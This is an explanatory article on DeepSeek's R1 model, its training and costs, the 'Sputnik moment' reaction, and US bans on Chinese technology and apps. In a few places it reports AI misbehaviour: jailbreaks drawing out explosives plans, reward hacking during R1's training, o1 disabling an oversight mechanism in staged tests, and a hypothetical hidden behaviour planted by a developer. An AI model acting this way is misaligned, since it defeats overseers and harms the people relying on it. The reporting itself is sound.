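# DeepSeek R1 and the judging of AI models by national origin

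## DeepSeek R1, three kinds of model risk, and earlier bans on foreign technology

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that builds large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems in mathematics and programming, and let anyone download it. Technology stocks fell sharply a week later. The release also posed a problem for US officials, who had spent more than a year working out how to test the most advanced models for danger. Nearly all of those models were American, whereas R1 came from a country that Washington classes as an adversary. Over the next two years legislators, agencies and government testers increasingly judged models by their developer's country, and in 2026 the government ordered DeepSeek off federal civilian systems.

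Whether national origin is a good test depends on what a person is using when they "use DeepSeek" and what they fear from it. Both questions have several answers, which people tend to conflate.

### What DeepSeek released

In its release notice, DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 performed on par with o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released a few months earlier. DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, under the MIT License, which lets anyone copy, alter and sell the material. Users may also distil R1, which means training another model on its outputs so that the new model acquires some of R1's abilities. DeepSeek released six smaller models distilled from R1 on the same day. It also offered to run R1 for users at a price of $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one).

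DeepSeek's release is open-weight, not "fully open-source" as the company described it. Open-weight means that anyone may download the weights, whether or not the developer publishes the training data and code. The European Open Source AI Index, a project that checks such claims, found no training code in the repository. The only account it found of the underlying model's training data was the claim that it came to 14.8 trillion tokens in Chinese and English. Outsiders can therefore run and probe R1 but cannot look up what went into it.

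R1 is also a reasoning model. An ordinary chatbot starts its answer straight away, so on a hard problem its first few words may commit it to a wrong approach. A reasoning model first produces a long stretch of working, in which it tries a method, checks it and perhaps drops it, before giving an answer. OpenAI hid o1's working from users, but R1 displays its working in full, as *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out at the time.

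The habit comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, each attempt is scored, and training shifts the weights towards the attempts that scored well. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek did this. The company took its existing base model, which has 671 billion weights, and trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. For each question the model produced 16 answers, and simple rules checked whether the final answer was right and whether the working was in the required place. The credit for each answer was its reward minus the average reward of the 16, divided by their standard deviation, so an answer gained only if it scored above the average for that question. DeepSeek gave the model no examples of good reasoning, but its working still grew longer, and in some passages it breaks off with "wait"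 and starts a derivation again. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for school pupils, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the team therefore started with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and then ran reinforcement learning. They next retrained the model on a large set of selected answers and general writing, and ran reinforcement learning again with added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey updated since R1 appeared, puts the set at about 800,000 samples. It also says that rewards for right answers come first because fragile reasoning skills need a reliable signal, and that softer judgements about tone and safety can wait until those skills are solid.

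### Three ways of using it

Many people met R1 through DeepSeek's hosted service, which includes a phone app, a chat website, and a programming interface that lets other software send text to the model. DeepSeek runs the model on its own servers and receives whatever the user types. As early as July 2024, DeepSeek's privacy policy stated that this information was stored on servers in the People's Republic of China, and the law firm Ropes & Gray, in *DeepSeek* (2025), read the policy the same way in January 2025. The firm also noted that DeepSeek reserved the right to train on what it collected, share it with advertising and analytics partners, and use it to meet legal obligations. Michigan Public's *International regulators probe how DeepSeek is using data* (2025) reported that privacy experts advised users to keep identifying or very personal details out of the chat.

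Many American companies have similar clauses, but Chinese law sets DeepSeek's "legal obligations", and it requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work. The US Supreme Court made this point about TikTok's owner in January 2025, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel repeated it in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026). So DeepSeek, the partners it shares with, and, if it asks, the Chinese government can see a user's text on the hosted service.

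Running the original weights on computers DeepSeek doesn't control keeps users' data from the company. An American company can download the files and use them to answer its employees' questions on a server in Virginia. The server's operator can see the text, but DeepSeek cannot. BGR, a consumer technology site, told its readers that if they run a model on their own laptops, they never contact DeepSeek's servers, so DeepSeek has nothing to collect. A laptop can hold only one of the small distilled versions. The full model needs a server with many specialist chips, so a firm that wants it will often rent one from an American cloud provider, which then handles the data. The weights are a very large table of numbers and cannot open a network connection, though the software around them can.

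The licence also lets a company alter the weights and sell the result under its own name. The American search company Perplexity did this in February 2025 with R1 1776, a version it had retrained to answer questions about Chinese politics that the original avoided. With a product like this, the user's text goes to the company that makes it and to any cloud provider that company rents from. DeepSeek again receives nothing. The user may not know that the product is built on a Chinese model.

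Moving the server determines who can read the data but doesn't change how the model behaves. Any slant that DeepSeek's training left in answers about Taiwan would remain in the downloaded model, as would something more sinister, such as a tendency to write insecure code for certain kinds of customer. Retraining may remove all or only part of such behavior. Because DeepSeek kept its training data private, outsiders can only find these problems by testing the model.

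### Three grounds for calling a model risky

A dangerous capability is one that could cause grave harm no matter who built the model, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Guo and colleagues give a fairly modest example from R1. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its training and filters should make it refuse, can draw out plans for making explosives, and better reasoning makes such plans more workable. They rate R1's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024, and concede that further training of a public model could undo its protections. Open-weight models in general have this last weakness, and it applies just as much to the Llama models that Meta published from California.

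Misalignment is a model's pursuit of goals its developers or users did not intend. DeepSeek encountered a small case while training R1, and it had nothing to do with the Chinese government. In the final round, DeepSeek scored general answers with a second model that stood in for human preferences. It used those scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score through a shortcut without giving better answers.

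Adversary-origin risk is the risk people attribute to a model because its developer works in, or answers to, a state that their government treats as an adversary. For example, a federal employee who pastes a draft contract into DeepSeek's app sends it to a server in China.

These can vary independently. The smallest distilled version of R1, used offline on a laptop to check a teenager's algebra homework, is still Chinese in origin, but it's hard to say what harm could follow. If a laboratory in Paris published weights that could talk a novice through culturing a pathogen, they would be dangerous even though France belongs to NATO. The risks found in real models don't follow nationality either. In December 2024 OpenAI rated its own o1 "medium" for chemical and biological risk, because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. In the same month Apollo Research,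 a British testing group, reported that o1 sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism in staged tests. If R1 was on par with o1, as DeepSeek claimed, someone worried only about capability had about as much reason to examine one as the other, with an extra worry about R1 because its weights were public.

A developer might deliberately train a model to have a hidden behaviour that serves the developer's government. This case falls between misalignment and adversary-origin risk. The users did not intend the behaviour, so it counts as misalignment by the definition above. But the developer did intend it, and the only reason to suspect it in advance is who the developer is. It seems best to treat this as adversary-origin risk that shows up in the model's behaviour, so tests on the weights could in principle find it.

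Capability and misalignment are properties of the model, and a laboratory with a copy of the weights can measure them, at least roughly. Most of the argument about origin concerns the company, including where its servers are, which laws bind it, and who its officers know. Benchmark scores are not evidence about those matters, and a company's location is not evidence of whether its model can help someone make a nerve agent.

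### How governments described the danger before R1

Until January 2025, official statements about advanced AI dealt almost entirely with what models could do and whether people could control them. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on "frontier" AI, roughly the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The signatories warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm from deliberate misuse or from a failure to keep such systems in line with human intentions, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns. China signed alongside the United States, and would hardly have done so if the declaration had treated Chinese models as a danger in themselves.

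The follow-up meeting in Seoul in May 2024 took the same approach. Ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, which called for cooperation on AI safety, innovation and inclusion. A day later, a larger group of ministers said a model might pose a severe risk if it gave real help to someone building a chemical or biological weapon, or if it evaded human oversight through deception or by copying itself without permission. China did not join the ministers' statement, but the Chinese company Zhipu AI joined the voluntary safety commitments that 16 developers made at Seoul, on the same terms as OpenAI and Google.

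The United States built its first testing body around this picture. The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They measured help with biology, help with cyberattacks, and skill at software and AI development. Both models were American, and the testers would have had no use for a question about the developer's nationality. (The Commerce Department renamed the institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.)

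Before R1, US policy on AI dealt with national origin through rules about hardware. Export controls had limited the sale of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models on American machines. Those measures were meant to slow Chinese developers, and they didn't cover what an American agency should do with a good Chinese model that was free to download. President Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out.

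### Earlier exclusions by origin

For that question officials had an older practice to draw on, one that grew up around telephone networks and antivirus software.

In October 2012 the House Intelligence Committee recommended that government systems exclude equipment and components from Huawei and ZTE, two large Chinese makers of telecoms gear. It also urged private network operators to look for other suppliers. Its investigators had examined the companies' ties to the Chinese state and the Communist Party, and how those ties might enable espionage. The committee concluded that the two firms "cannot be trusted to be free of foreign state influence". This finding was about a lack of assurance, and David Dai Shu, ZTE's director of global public affairs, challenged it in a statement carried by The Fonecast. "This finding would apply to any company operating in China," he said, adding that the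 committee had not accused ZTE of any pattern of unethical or illegal behaviour.

His logic was sound, because a test that every Chinese firm fails reflects China's laws and politics and shows very little about ZTE. But the committee's defenders can reasonably reply that a clean record offers little protection when equipment carries a country's phone calls for twenty years, because Beijing could later pressure a supplier that has behaved well so far. Congress adopted that view in August 2018, when it barred federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment. That December it passed a supply-chain act that set up a general procedure for excluding suppliers.

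Kaspersky, a Moscow company that sells antivirus software, had lost its federal business the year before. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security, in *Removal of Kaspersky-Branded Products* (2017), gave civilian agencies 30 days to list the company's products, 60 to plan their removal and 90 to begin removing them. To explain the order, Jeanette Manfra, a department official, told Congress that Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, and that Russian law let the security services compel the company's help and intercept traffic on Russian networks. She also cited the deep access that any antivirus software has to the machine it protects. The department's case did not depend on Kaspersky having done anything wrong, since the risk, according to its statement quoted in The Moscow Times (2017), was that Moscow could exploit the software "whether acting on its own or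 in collaboration with Kaspersky". Kaspersky Lab (2017) replied that it had no inappropriate ties with any government.

Congress then extended the ban to the whole federal government, and Kaspersky sued. The company called the law a bill of attainder, an act of the legislature that punishes a named party without trial, which the Constitution forbids. Judge Tatel (2018), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the claim in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*. He accepted that Congress could not know the software would do harm, but said it need not wait for proof when the probability of harm was more than trivial and the possible damage very large. The law also stopped only the government's own use and left everyone else free to buy the software.

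Kaspersky's best argument, which resembled ZTE's, was that many security companies operate in Russia, so a fair law would cover every firm that keeps servers there or gives information to Russian intelligence. Tatel answered that Congress had heard evidence about Kaspersky in particular and could reasonably find that its Russian ties differed "in degree and kind" from those of other firms. The ruling depended on a hostile state with a record of cyber operations, the company's specific ties to that state, and a product with unusual access to federal machines, rather than on nationality alone. It would be hard to argue that a set of weights on an isolated American server meets the last condition. DeepSeek's hosted app comes closer because it takes in whatever users give it, but a chat website has far less access to a user's machine than antivirus software does.

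The Kaspersky measures also differed in how they treated Kaspersky code embedded in other companies' software. The department exempted it, but Congress covered anything that Kaspersky had developed "in whole or in part". Anyone writing a rule about DeepSeek faces the same choice over products built on a modified R1.

With TikTok, the concern shifted towards data. In December 2022 Congress told the executive branch to remove the video app, then owned by the Beijing company ByteDance, from federal devices. *"No TikTok on Government Devices" Implementation Guidance* (Young, 2023) gave agencies 30 days to do so, extended the ban to equipment that contractors use for federal work, and allowed narrow exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Young offered no rationale of her own beyond mentioning ByteDance's headquarters. Chris DeRusha, the federal chief information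 security officer, gave the press one, saying that the administration had invested in "curbing foreign adversaries' access to Americans' data" (Fortune, 2023). The Office of Legal Counsel later described the law's purpose in much the same way.

This ban has since ended, in a way that bears on R1. In July 2026 the office concluded that the law no longer covered the American version of TikTok, even though the app looks "outwardly identical" to the old one. A joint venture with a majority of American investors now runs it, keeps US user data in a cloud belonging to the American company Oracle, and is retraining the recommendation algorithm on that data. ByteDance holds 19.9% of the venture, just under the 20% at which a 2024 law counts an app as under foreign control. The office relied on a letter from the venture's own general counsel for information about the safeguards. *Rescission of M-23-13*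 (Vought, 2026) then withdrew Young's instructions. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* objected that ByteDance still owns a significant stake and that the app is plainly a successor to the banned one. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, in remarks that EPIC reposted from *FedScoop* (2026), saw "very little benefit for very high risk".

The law had covered apps "developed or provided by" ByteDance, and the government's lawyers considered the two verbs separately. The law does not apply to DeepSeek, but the distinction fits R1 fairly well. DeepSeek both developed and provides the hosted service. When an American company runs the original weights on its own server, DeepSeek is still the developer but no longer the provider. If the model has been retrained, even "developed" becomes arguable. The lawyers held that TikTok's new operators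 had revised its most critical component, so the current code was no longer ByteDance's. It is far less clear whether a few weeks of further training changes a model with 671 billion weights as much.

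## The January 2025 release and the "Sputnik moment"

In January 2025, American investors and politicians mostly wanted to know whether China had caught up in AI, and many of them compared R1's release to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. Disputes about servers and retrained weights came later.

### From the release to the fall in Nvidia's shares

People who followed the field already knew of DeepSeek. The company had previewed R1 in November 2024. On 26 December it released V3, the base model for R1, and reported in a paper that training had cost under $6 million. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's inauguration. The next day Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to build data centres in the United States.

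DeepSeek's chat app was free. OpenAI charged developers $60 for a million tokens of o1's output, about 27 times DeepSeek's price for R1, according to VentureBeat. Fortune (2025) reported that people had downloaded the chat app 1.6 million times by 25 January and that it led the iPhone charts in several countries. It reached the top of Apple's App Store on 26 January, as Axios' *DeepSeek resets the board* (2025) noted the next morning.

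On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, fell by about 17%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company, according to NTD's *Trump Says China's DeepSeek a 'Wake-Up Call' for US Tech Companies* (2025). The market as a whole lost about $1 trillion. Investors feared that if a good model needed so few chips, the big technology companies would buy fewer.

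Nothing new came out on the day share prices fell. R1 had been public for a week and the cost figure for a month. *The real DeepSeek revelation* (Albergotti, 2025) blames the fall on a weekend of overheated posts and headlines, and notes that Nvidia's shares recovered a little that Tuesday. The fall shows when investors noticed DeepSeek, but it is poor evidence of how good R1 was.

Speaking to House Republicans that Monday at his resort near Miami, Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. Nolan (2025) reported in *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech* that he also thought a faster and cheaper method could be good for the country. House Speaker Mike Johnson took a harder line the same day, accusing China of stealing intellectual property and calling its progress a serious threat to American security, in remarks collected by the law firm Mintz (2025).

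Others used R1 to support positions they already held. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said it showed Trump was right to revoke President Biden's AI order, according to the consultancy FGS Global (2025). Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) reported that Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, wondered whether the model was as powerful as DeepSeek said. Sam Altman of OpenAI, by contrast, called R1 impressive for its price and promised better models of his own, and Aravind Srinivas of Perplexity told CNBC that the Chinese were innovating as well as copying.

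### Who first said "Sputnik moment"

The phrase was an old one, and it had earlier described a Chinese reaction to Western AI. In a 2018 book, Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, used it for the shock Chinese people felt when a program from Google's DeepMind beat their best Go player.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, seems to have been the first to call DeepSeek's success the industry's Sputnik moment. He told Albergotti this more than two weeks before the crash. R1 was not yet out, so he must have had V3 or the preview in mind. In an interview with Brunswick Review's *A Race for the World*, also from before the release, he said only that the United States "could be heading towards" such a moment, and estimated the American lead at six months to three years. Lehane wanted more investment. He said that about $175 billion of infrastructure money was uncommitted and would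 go to projects backed by either the United States or China. OpenAI, which was about to become the main beneficiary of Stargate, had an obvious interest in where that money went.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the phrase "Sputnik moment" famous on Sunday 26 January with a one-line post, reproduced in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'* (Hetzner, 2025). The post gave no explanation, but it probably wasn't meant as a warning against the model, since Andreessen had called R1 a gift to the world two days earlier. His business partner was also positive in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (Rampell, 2025), which argued that Sputnik had prompted the United States to make the effort that put men on the moon. Investors responded by selling, although the people who spread the comparison meant it as a call to build.

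On Monday, the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer applied the phrase "Sputnik moment" to "today's announcement from China" in a Senate floor speech, *Artificial Intelligence* (Schumer, 2025), although DeepSeek had announced nothing that day. In a second speech on Tuesday, he recalled that America had won the space race and asked both parties to do more on AI.

### How far the comparison holds

The Soviet Union put Sputnik 1 into orbit on 4 October 1957. The satellite weighed 184 pounds and did little more than transmit a radio signal. The rocket that carried it, the R-7, alarmed American defence planners because Soviet engineers had designed it to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It had flown its first successful long-range test that August. According to RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, President Eisenhower argued in 1958 that a lasting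 gap in space technology would threaten American leadership and security. That year Congress created NASA and put federal money into science teaching.

Sputnik was the first satellite launched by any country, but R1 came four months after OpenAI first previewed the same kind of model. R1 showed only that a Chinese company could match that kind of model on mathematics and programming. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, an American competitor, wrote that R1 essentially replicated OpenAI's o1. He judged V3 to be close to American models seven to ten months older.

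Reason's *Is This New Chinese AI a 'Sputnik Moment'?* (2025) reported that Andrew Mayne, a former OpenAI employee, instead called R1 a "Buran moment". Buran was a Soviet space shuttle that looked much like the American one and flew once, seven years after the American shuttle's first flight. Unlike the Sputnik comparison, this one correctly puts the American version first, but it undersells R1, which trailed o1 by only months and which a great many Americans were using within a week.

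The Sputnik comparison fails most clearly on secrecy. The Soviet government hid the R-7's design and kept the name of its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, from the public until he died in 1966. DeepSeek published a paper on its methods and released the model's weights for free. Within ten days of the release, Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 from their own data centres. Any American laboratory could copy what was useful in DeepSeek's methods, which made a lead hard to keep.

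Commentators also disagree about how DeepSeek's ownership affects the Sputnik comparison. Zakaria, in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, thought the episode was in some ways bigger than Sputnik. A state programme launched the satellite, and few people concluded that the Soviet economy was ahead in general, whereas DeepSeek is a private company. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, replied in effect that the analogy revealed more about American neuroses than about DeepSeek. RUSI, a defence institute in London, also saw no turning point in the competition.

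The comparison also concerns a different fear from the three set out earlier. In 1957 Americans feared the Soviet Union's new abilities. Someone who calls R1 a Sputnik is likewise talking about China's abilities, which would be just as troubling if every copy of R1 stayed in China. The comparison is therefore no reason to think that the model is unsafe to run.

### What the $5.6 million covered

The figure that alarmed investors belongs to V3, as Schwartz and Garfinkle (2025), in *After pouring billions into AI, venture capital faces a reckoning*, pointed out the day after the crash. DeepSeek's V3 paper gives the sum:

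2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million

The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the figure estimates what the final training run would have cost a customer who rented the hardware. DeepSeek stated in the same paper that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries, the purchase of the chips, and the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. Guo and colleagues later put the cost of that reinforcement learning at about $294,000.

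The figure of 2.788 million chip-hours for training V3 is believable. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each weight in use. V3 uses only 37 billion of its weights on any one token, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over the reported hours, that averages about 330 trillion operations a second per chip. This is about a third of an H800's rated speed at 16-bit precision and a sixth at 8-bit precision, which DeepSeek used for much of the work. Neither fraction would be surprising for a large training run. The check assumes that the token count is right, which outsiders cannot confirm.

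DeepSeek as a company had spent far more. According to Newcomer, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated its hardware spending at well above $500 million and said the company started its chip cluster in 2021. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion, but said he couldn't be certain the reports were true.

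Amodei accepted the $6 million figure but objected to comparing the cost of one DeepSeek training run with the entire budgets of American companies. He wrote that his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much, which is a large saving but far less than a thousandfold one. He argued that even this saving was normal, guessing that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. V3 was also weaker than the best American models by what he called a generous factor of two. Together, these two factors mean a model like V3 could cost an eighth as much as its year-old American rivals and still fit the trend.

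Amodei sells a competing product, did not disclose Sonnet's exact cost, and was guessing at the fourfold rate. But anyone can check his main distinction, between the cost of one training run and a company's total spending, in DeepSeek's own paper. He thought the new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected saving. By his account, the economics of AI had hardly changed, and the developer's nationality explained much of the event's importance.

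A less careful version of the cost dispute had appeared before the crash. On 24 January Neal Khosla, who runs a health start-up and whose father was an early investor in OpenAI, posted that DeepSeek was a "ccp state psyop" that faked its costs to justify low prices and undercut American companies. He gave no evidence in the post. The open weights weaken his claim about prices, since American cloud companies could run R1 themselves and measure what it cost to serve.

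### Four readings of the same release

Export controls on chips drew the sharpest disagreement. *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*, published by Brookings on 29 January 2025, presented R1 as a sign that the policy was backfiring. It said that a shortage of chips had led Chinese engineers to use them more efficiently, so rules meant to slow China might be speeding it up, while American firms lost sales. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* likewise said that R1 called into question the assumption that access to the best chips guaranteed an American lead.

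Amodei drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that when training gets cheaper, companies spend the same amount or more to train a better model instead of buying fewer chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. China might smuggle tens of thousands of chips, but it would struggle to hide a purchase of millions. Well-enforced export controls would therefore determine whether China had such systems at the same time as the United States.

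Amodei also denied that DeepSeek had beaten the export controls. The US government had allowed sales of the H800 until October 2023 and still allowed sales of the H20, a weaker chip. A model trained largely on chips that were legal to buy provides little evidence about the effect of banning them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, never money. On the evidence from that winter, Amodei seems to have the stronger argument about what had already happened. It is much harder to settle whether scarcity also made DeepSeek's engineers more inventive, because nobody can observe the same team with unlimited chips.

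Amodei wrote that he did not see DeepSeek's staff as adversaries. They seemed to him to be curious researchers, but "beholden to an authoritarian government". The House committee made a similar argument against Huawei, but Amodei used it to support limits on what Americans sell to China, not on which models Americans may run.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that R1 showed open models overtaking closed ones, and that people who saw it as China overtaking the United States had misread it. DeepSeek had built on published research and free software, some of it Meta's, and others could now build on DeepSeek's work. This view suited Meta, which gave away its own models. R1 was only partly open, however, because DeepSeek did not release its training data.

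Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who chaired an international report on AI safety published that same week, told *The Guardian* that a closer race is usually bad for safety. He reasoned that developers who believe they are far ahead can be careful, but are tempted to hurry when a rival catches up. *Fortune* carried a related warning from a researcher leaving OpenAI, who called the race towards human-level AI a "very risky gamble". Both warnings apply to American laboratories as much as to DeepSeek. If Bengio was right, R1 could make the world less safe by leading competitors to rush, even if the model itself was not dangerous.

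### What Congress took up

Lawmakers in Washington took up the case for tighter controls within days. On 30 January John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House committee on China, asked the national security adviser to consider restricting the chips DeepSeek relied on. BusinessWorld's *Lawmakers urge Trump to consider new curbs on Nvidia chips* named the H20 as their main target. A day earlier, Senator Josh Hawley had introduced a much broader bill to ban both imports of AI technology from China and exports to it, but it made little progress. Through executive decisions, the administration imposed the tightening Amodei wanted by restricting the H20 in April 2025, then partly reversed it that summer.

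The same letter of 30 January asked for measures to protect Americans' data, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025). It thus joined two problems that need different remedies, because taking DeepSeek's app off an official's phone doesn't slow Chinese research, and withholding chips doesn't protect text that Americans have already sent to China. Bills on the use of Chinese models soon followed, starting with government devices in February. In June, members of both parties proposed to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies altogether. Newsday reported that Moolenaar opened a hearing that day by declaring "a new Cold War".

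Other lawmakers took R1 as a reason to help American developers. At a House hearing, some witnesses asked for more federal research money and others for a national law to override state rules on AI, according to TechTarget. The House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The White House's AI plan that July encouraged American open-weight models, in line with LeCun's enthusiasm for openness, but no statute did. Bengio's warning seems to have produced no bill in Congress, where legislators often spoke of a race, nearly always as a reason to speed up AI development.

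### Kimi K3 and the second "Sputnik moment"

A year after the release, the alarm looked overdone. Siegler (2026) wrote in *DeepSought* that the Sputnik moment had "sputtered", and DeepSeek's app had dropped out of the 500 most popular in the United States.

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, about four times as many as R1. It beat several leading American systems on some benchmarks, according to *China's Moonshot AI launched its largest model ever* (Tolomia, 2026). Compare the Cloud's *Kimi K3's benchmark results spark 'AI Sputnik moment' warnings among technology influencers* reported that GlobalData, a firm that tracks social media, found that prominent commentators had immediately revived the old phrase, calling K3 an "AI Sputnik moment". *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) explicitly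 compared K3 with R1.

K3's release differed from R1's in some details, however. K3 undercut the top American models but was priced higher than any previous Chinese model. Its release also alarmed investors in Moonshot's Chinese rivals, and shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell sharply, according to The Standard's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 debut seen as AI's next DeepSeek Moment*. DeepSeek had released R1's weights on the first day, but Moonshot promised K3's for 27 July, so the first verdicts came from people who could use K3 only as a hosted service. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that early benchmarks might overstate K3's reliability. One commentator told Axios that American laboratories were "clearly worried", because their chief executives were lobbying Washington against open-weight models, a field that Chinese companies now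 led.

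## Bans on government devices in 2025

The Navy imposed the first American restriction on DeepSeek on Friday 24 January 2025, three days before Nvidia's shares fell. It emailed its members telling them not to use DeepSeek's AI "in any capacity". The email cited "potential security and ethical concerns associated with the model's origin and usage", according to CNBC's *NASA becomes latest federal agency to block China's DeepSeek* (2025). By mid-April other federal agencies, a dozen states and several foreign governments had also imposed restrictions, mostly on DeepSeek's app and website. Officials gave different reasons, some of which would justify a much wider ban than others.

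### Federal agencies

The Navy soon played down its email. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported the Navy's complaint that people had misread internal correspondence as a ban specifically on DeepSeek, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the service already had guidance against using open-source AI for official work. Even if that is true, a rule against all open-source AI doesn't explain why the email mentioned DeepSeek's origin.

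Pentagon employees had been connecting their work computers to DeepSeek's servers in China for at least two days when the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, moved to block the website late on Tuesday 28 January. Some staff could still reach it on Wednesday, according to *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek's chatbot for days before block* (2025), a Bloomberg report published in The Star. Military personnel had also downloaded an earlier release of DeepSeek's code to their workstations in the autumn of 2024. Security teams allowed this because they hadn't noticed the connection to China. In January, some of the military services began searching machines for code from Chinese chatbots and removing it, so the teams seem to have learned something new about the developer rather than the code.

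Ted Budd (2025), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the Pentagon on 10 February to ask how many employees had connected to DeepSeek and whether Chinese servers had been able to take sensitive information. The press accounts established that people at the Pentagon had used the chatbot, but not how many or what they had typed into it.

The same week, the House's chief administrative officer told congressional offices that DeepSeek was "unauthorized for official House use". On 31 January NASA blocked the service and forbade staff to give it agency data, because DeepSeek's servers "operate outside of the United States, raising national security and privacy concerns". In March, Freifeld (2025) reported in *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say* that Commerce Department bureaus had told staff not to download or view anything related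 to DeepSeek. The email she saw gave little reason beyond keeping the department's systems safe, but it described DeepSeek as "Chinese based".

The Navy objected to where the model came from, and NASA to where its servers were. Taken literally, NASA's reason would rule out a French chatbot that runs in Paris but allow R1 on a server in Virginia. The Navy's reason would allow the French chatbot and rule out R1 even on the Virginia server.

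Some agencies did not need a new rule for DeepSeek because their existing rules applied equally to it and ChatGPT. The Department of Agriculture blocked public AI platforms as a group, and the Air Force prohibited staff from putting sensitive information into any commercial chatbot without approval.

### State bans

Texas was the first state to issue a ban, on 31 January. In the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps* (2025), Greg Abbott said he would not let the Communist Party "infiltrate our state's critical infrastructure through data-harvesting AI and social media apps". He listed DeepSeek, the social networks RedNote and Lemon8, and the share-trading apps Webull, Tiger Brokers and Moomoo. The ban also covered employees' own phones if they used them for work. A chatbot and a brokerage app have only their Chinese ties and the personal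 data they collect in common, so Abbott's list had very little to do with AI as such.

New York followed on 10 February and named only DeepSeek. A statement from Governor Kathy Hochul's office, reproduced in the National Law Review, cited the company's "connection to foreign government surveillance and censorship" and said DeepSeek could harvest data and steal technology secrets. Censorship is an odd reason to ban an app from government devices, because a chatbot that avoids questions about Tiananmen Square gives worse answers but doesn't leak a state's files by doing so.

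Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, signed his order the next day. It too named only DeepSeek, but it also covered the company's other applications. He wrote that the chatbot "raises significant security and privacy concerns" and, unusually, specified them. *Banning the Use of DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence on State Government Technology* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025) cites four findings by outside researchers: code linked to a Chinese state telecoms company, a missing protection in the iPhone app, an exposed database, and a test in which the model failed to refuse harmful requests.

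By 8 April a dozen states had announced bans, according to StateTech's *These States Have Banned DeepSeek* (2025).

| State | Date in 2025 | What officials banned |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 31 January | DeepSeek, RedNote, Lemon8, Webull, Tiger Brokers, Moomoo |
| New York | 10 February | DeepSeek |
| Virginia | 11 February | DeepSeek and the company's other applications |
| Iowa | 19 February | DeepSeek and several other Chinese-made apps |
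| South Dakota | March | DeepSeek, RedNote |
| Nebraska | 5 March | Software that affiliates of the Communist Party created or own |
| Tennessee | 6 March | DeepSeek, Manus |
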